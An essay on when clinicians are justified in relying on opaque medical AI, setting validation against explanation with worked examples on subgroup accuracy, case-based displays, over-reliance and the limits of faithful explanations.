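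Each clinic has little incentive to consider how its choices affect the others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A clinic might sensibly replace a doctor who is right 90% of the time with a model that is right 92% of the time, but if all the clinics switch to the same model, they lose much of their ability to catch one another's mistakes.

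Case-based explanations could add to the problem. Doctors remember different patients, but a thousand clinics that share an archive would all retrieve the same mislabelled lesion. If the display also omits the base rate, doctors who tend to neglect base rates will misread it in the same direction. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of patients. A doctor who catches nine out of ten of its mistakes reduces the error rate to 1%, provided she doesn't overrule any right answers. If the similar cases persuade her to accept half of the wrong outputs, 5% of patients still get the wrong diagnosis, and her review loses nearly half its benefit.

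## The proposal to rely on validation instead of explanation

A clinic could also set explanations aside and look only at how often a system is right. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions. On the validation view, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and medical devices. On the explanation view, she also needs an explanation of how the system arrived at that output.

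Both positions are about using an output, which involves more than believing it. The validation view is much easier to defend as an account of when to believe an output than of when to use one, provided the tests covered patients like the one the doctor is treating.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London defends the validation view by pointing out how often doctors rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases doctors had better evidence that the drug helped than they had for any theory of why it did.

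London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, and her explanation is good evidence that it will. Knowledge of disease is much less complete, so a convincing explanation in medicine is weaker evidence. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

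About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers presumably had a plausible account of how each would work. A plausible mechanism is weak evidence that a treatment works, because treatments that fail usually have one too.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". That objection doesn't apply to interpretable models that are equally accurate, as Grote hoped models like the one for mammograms would be.

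The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a scan depends on the machine that made it, while an aspirin tablet is the same at every hospital. A system's success at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence that it will work at the next. London allows for this by asking regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also asks for tests on several sets of data, trials that compare the system with standard care and measure patients' health, and audits after release. A high score on held-out data would meet only a small part of these requirements.

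### What makes an algorithm reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism, the version of reliabilism for algorithms, to medical AI. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculation. Four kinds of evidence indicate that an algorithm is reliable:

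- **Verification and validation:** the program's answers agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** its results reflect real features of the problem and not a quirk of the model.
- **A history of implementations:** the methods used to build it have worked before, and its developers have avoided those that failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the field have judged the system and its results.

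Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't remove the problem of opacity. If a second program attributes a diagnosis of skin cancer to the shape of a mole, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to explanations that another program adds afterwards. It has less force against a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose retrieved cases are part of its calculation, or against a stored scan that a radiologist can inspect herself.

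They are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later propose it as an additional indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, the use of sound scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant community. He thinks test accuracy alone is not enough, and illustrates this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from ID photos. Its AUROC was 0.954. Durán describes this as right about 95% of the time, although AUROC measures how well a model ranks people, not how often it is right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that the original result was real. Durán replies that nobody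 is justified on this basis in believing that someone is a criminal, because the network's categories have no connection to research on crime.

His conclusion is surely right, but one can reach it by asking how reliable the network would be in use. About 40% of the photos showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. Suppose the network flags 90% of criminals and 10% of everyone else. In a town where 1% of people are criminals, only about 8% of the people it flags would be criminals. The two sets of photos might also have differed in ways unrelated to crime. Scientific knowledge and outside scrutiny matter here mainly because they help people foresee that a high test score won't carry over to real use.

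Durán admits that his account doesn't settle how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. A hospital can use them as a list of evidence to ask for, but the account gives it no rule for deciding when it has enough.

He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. This disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but it does mean that a hospital in Copenhagen couldn't assume the American results would hold there.

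### Why rely on the system here?

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", an account of why they should rely on a system in their own setting. It covers what the designers assumed, which patients the training data came from, how clinicians took part in the design, how the system performed on site, and when its next audit is due.

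They describe a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. It was about 90% accurate after training on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system did much worse or could not read them. The nurses who had to use it found it a burden.

An institutional explanation can also clarify what an output means. Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Doctors thought this was a mistake, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Hospitals treated asthmatics so aggressively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

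Theunissen and Browning doubt that an ordinary explanation would have helped. It would have named asthma as the main reason for the low risk, which was what puzzled the doctors. Showing similar cases could have been worse, because earlier asthmatic patients who survived would have seemed to confirm that this patient could safely go home, unless the doctors also saw that those patients had been in intensive care. The hospital needed to know that the predictions assumed normal treatment, and the developer could have stated this once, for all patients.

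Theunissen and Browning present their proposal as an alternative to relying on accuracy scores or on explanations of single outputs. Much of it is better understood as a demand for more relevant validation. It also needs the same test as any other explanation, because a company can write a reassuring account of its design process as easily for a bad product as for a good one. The useful parts are therefore those a hospital can check, such as the date of the last audit or the list of machines that supplied the test scans.

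A program's accuracy can also change after release. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and continuing to use the program without an independent test was much harder to defend.

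### What an average of 95% can hide

Suppose a diagnostic system is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for the 10% of patients whose scans come from an older machine. It must then be about 97.8% accurate for everyone else.

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Newer machines | 900 | 880 | 20 | 97.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

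The older machine produces 10% of the scans and 60% of the errors. If a clinic learns that a scan came from the older machine, its confidence in the output should fall from 95% to 70%. A clinic that owns only the older machine would get wrong answers for 30% of its scans, even though the advertised accuracy of 95% is correct.

Lange proposes that a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI authority if the case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system probably didn't take into account.

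Staff can apply the rule only if someone notices that the machine matters. If the clinic records which machine made each scan, a small study could reveal the problem. Among 200 patients, about 20 would have had scans from the older machine. If the system was right about 14 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 48% to 85%, well below the advertised figure. From then on, staff could check which machine made each scan without needing an explanation.

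Similar cases could help if nobody had thought to compare the machines, or if the records didn't identify them, but the display would have to show whether the system had been right about each past patient. In the experiment on predicting income and professions, people nearly always overruled the AI when they saw that it had been wrong about both similar people.

Suppose the display shows ten similar scans and the clinic treats two or more past errors among them as a warning. If the system is wrong about a share *e* of the scans from which the ten are drawn, and the errors are independent, the chance of a warning is

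1 − (1 − e)¹⁰ − 10e(1 − e)⁹

For the older machine, *e* is 30%, which gives 85%. For the newer machines, it is 2.2%, which gives 2%. These figures apply if the ten similar scans always come from the same kind of machine as the new scan. The table compares this design with two less useful ones.

| Where the ten similar scans come from | Warnings, older machine | Warnings, newer machines | Output is right after a warning | Output is right without one |
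|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of machine | 85% | 2% | 75% | 97% |
| Any machine | 9% | 9% | 95% | 95% |
| Training data that the system has memorised | 0% | 0% | no warnings | 95% |

In the top row, the warning is very useful because a doctor who sees it should lower her confidence from 95% to 75% and perhaps order another scan. In the middle row, warnings appear equally often for both groups, so they carry no information. In the bottom row, the system appears to have been right about everyone.

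To get the result in the top row, the clinic needs follow-up results for enough patients scanned on the older machine, and the developer must not have used those patients for training. The program must also measure similarity by whatever causes the errors, which may conflict with the display's other purpose. A radiologist comparing lesions needs scans with similar lesions, whichever machine made them, but the warning works best when the scans share the same blur or noise.

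Another danger is that the archive may contain no scans from the older machine. The program would then retrieve ten scans from newer machines, which would usually show no more than one error, and the doctor would be reassured about a patient for whom the system is more likely to be wrong. So the clinic also has to validate the warning, by counting how often the system is wrong when the warning appears and when it doesn't.

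Durán mentions a similar use of past cases. To validate a system that predicts how a disease will progress, researchers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same type of the disease. Used this way, similar cases amount to a very small validation study for one kind of patient.

### Accurate systems and poor decisions

An accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. In reply to London, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes.

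In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) develops a broader version of this objection. He accepts for the sake of argument that outcomes are what matter, but argues that an accurate system can still make them worse. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. A group that saw no explanations was right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. This explains why they gained so little, but not why they did slightly worse. Either they tended to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong, or the test contained an unusually large share of the AI's mistakes.

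People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI. Those with an 85% accurate AI put in less time and effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

It is less clear that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions, which he attributes to the explanations not making systems understandable. He is more hopeful about explanations designed to make an output easier to check. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that existing methods can help, since even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

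An explanation can be informative and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a system gives 1,000 patients a yes-or-no diagnosis and is right about 950 of them. After reading the explanations, a doctor overrules 40% of the wrong outputs but also 10% of the right ones. She corrects 20 errors and introduces 95 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%. She is 1.5 times as likely to accept a right output as a wrong one, so the outputs she accepts are more likely to be right than the average output. But about 83% of the outputs she overrules were also right. When an explanation fails to convince her, she would do better to order another test than to overrule the system.

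A hospital should therefore validate the decisions doctors make with the system as well as the system's own answers. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. London's position is less vulnerable to this objection than a simple appeal to test accuracy, because the trials he recommends would measure those results.

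Buijsman also describes ways to use opaque systems without asking doctors to accept or reject a diagnosis. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty. In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and an AI examined each mammogram independently, and a flag from either could lead to further tests. Doctors base the final diagnosis on tests they understand, much as the physician in the first section remembers an earlier patient and then takes a blood sample.

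### Believing an output and acting on it

Buijsman explicitly limits his argument to normative justification, meaning whether it is right to use a system, and does not claim that justified belief requires an explanation. Durán and Jongsma make the same distinction but limit their claim to justified belief. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. They can agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, welcome this restriction but still see reasons for fear.

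Holm's defence of the explanation view also depends on what doctors must do with a system's output. In evidence-based medicine, they are supposed to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values, and in shared decision-making they weigh the options with the patient. Holm takes an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate and can list the side effects, but can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives. Holm thinks accuracy isn't enough here, although he accepts that validation can give the doctor good reason to think the system is right.

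The patient deserves more than a recommendation and an accuracy score, but she could get much of what she needs even if nobody could explain the model's calculation. She needs to know her chances of survival and recurrence under each treatment, what living with each would involve, and what the system was designed to maximise. If it ranks treatments only by expected survival, she may reasonably choose a lower-ranked one that suits her life better. Clinical studies and the developer's documentation could supply this information.

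Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. An explanation should give the motivating reason, which is what actually led to the decision. A justification gives a normative reason, which counts in favour of the decision whether or not it helped produce it. They compare justification to an appeal, where the appeals judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are legally sound and doesn't try to find out what actually led to the decision.

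They apply the distinction to an algorithm that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. Tom, a patient near the bottom of the list, is owed a moral defence of his position, such as one based on medical need and the likely benefit of a transplant. Understanding the algorithm wouldn't provide this. If a simple, fully transparent rule also lowered the priority of anyone who drove a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

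This is persuasive for decisions about how to distribute kidneys, but less helpful for a clinic that wants to know whether a lesion is malignant. The clinic's question is about facts, and an American appeals court usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them. Its review can therefore establish that a decision was defensible without showing that the facts were right. Babic and colleagues allow for this by requiring a model to be reliable as well as justifiable.

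Their distinction also applies to retrieved cases that the system never used, since such a case can support a diagnosis without having led to it.

### What reliability leaves open about the world

A clinic might seek both kinds of assurance by choosing a system that is reliable and has faithful explanations. Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this combination still doesn't establish how the world works, because measuring reliability and faithfulness never involves comparing how the model works with how the disease works.

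They give three cases, each harder to detect than the last. In the first, networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The explanations faithfully highlighted these markers, which predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. Validation at other hospitals can catch this kind of error.

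In the second case, validation can't reveal the problem. Suppose radiographers everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network could respond to the position instead of the disease and still pass every test. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would expose the error, but no such patient appears in ordinary practice. To detect it, someone would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions all its patients the same way.

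The third case is a model that is right about everything. Two programs can give identical answers by different methods. To count the bricks in a pile with rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n* bricks, one program adds the rows one at a time and the other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. Both are always right, and each could have a faithful explanation. Only the first works the way a bricklayer would build the pile, but the answers don't show which program that is.

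Oh and Jin don't object to relying on such models for prediction. Their argument is about claims that a feature in an explanation belongs to the mechanism of the disease. Such an explanation may suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes independent theory or experiments. For a hospital, the difference looks like this:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| This patient probably has the disease | Validation on similar patients, with similar equipment |
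| The system will still be reliable after the hospital changes how it positions patients | New tests, or knowledge of what the system relies on |
| Intensive care would lower this patient's risk | A clinical trial or other evidence about cause and effect |
| This feature of the image is part of how the disease works | Independent theory and experiments |

A hospital that uses a system only for diagnosis needs the first claim to be true, and Oh and Jin's argument does not challenge that claim. The hospital can rely on a network that responds to patients' positions as long as sick and healthy patients are still positioned differently. A faithful explanation becomes valuable when the hospital plans to change how patients are positioned, because it could show that the network's past accuracy will no longer be a guide to its future accuracy.

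The third claim matters most for the patients with asthma. A system can correctly predict that an asthmatic patient will survive pneumonia, but the hospital can't infer from that prediction what would happen if it sent him home.
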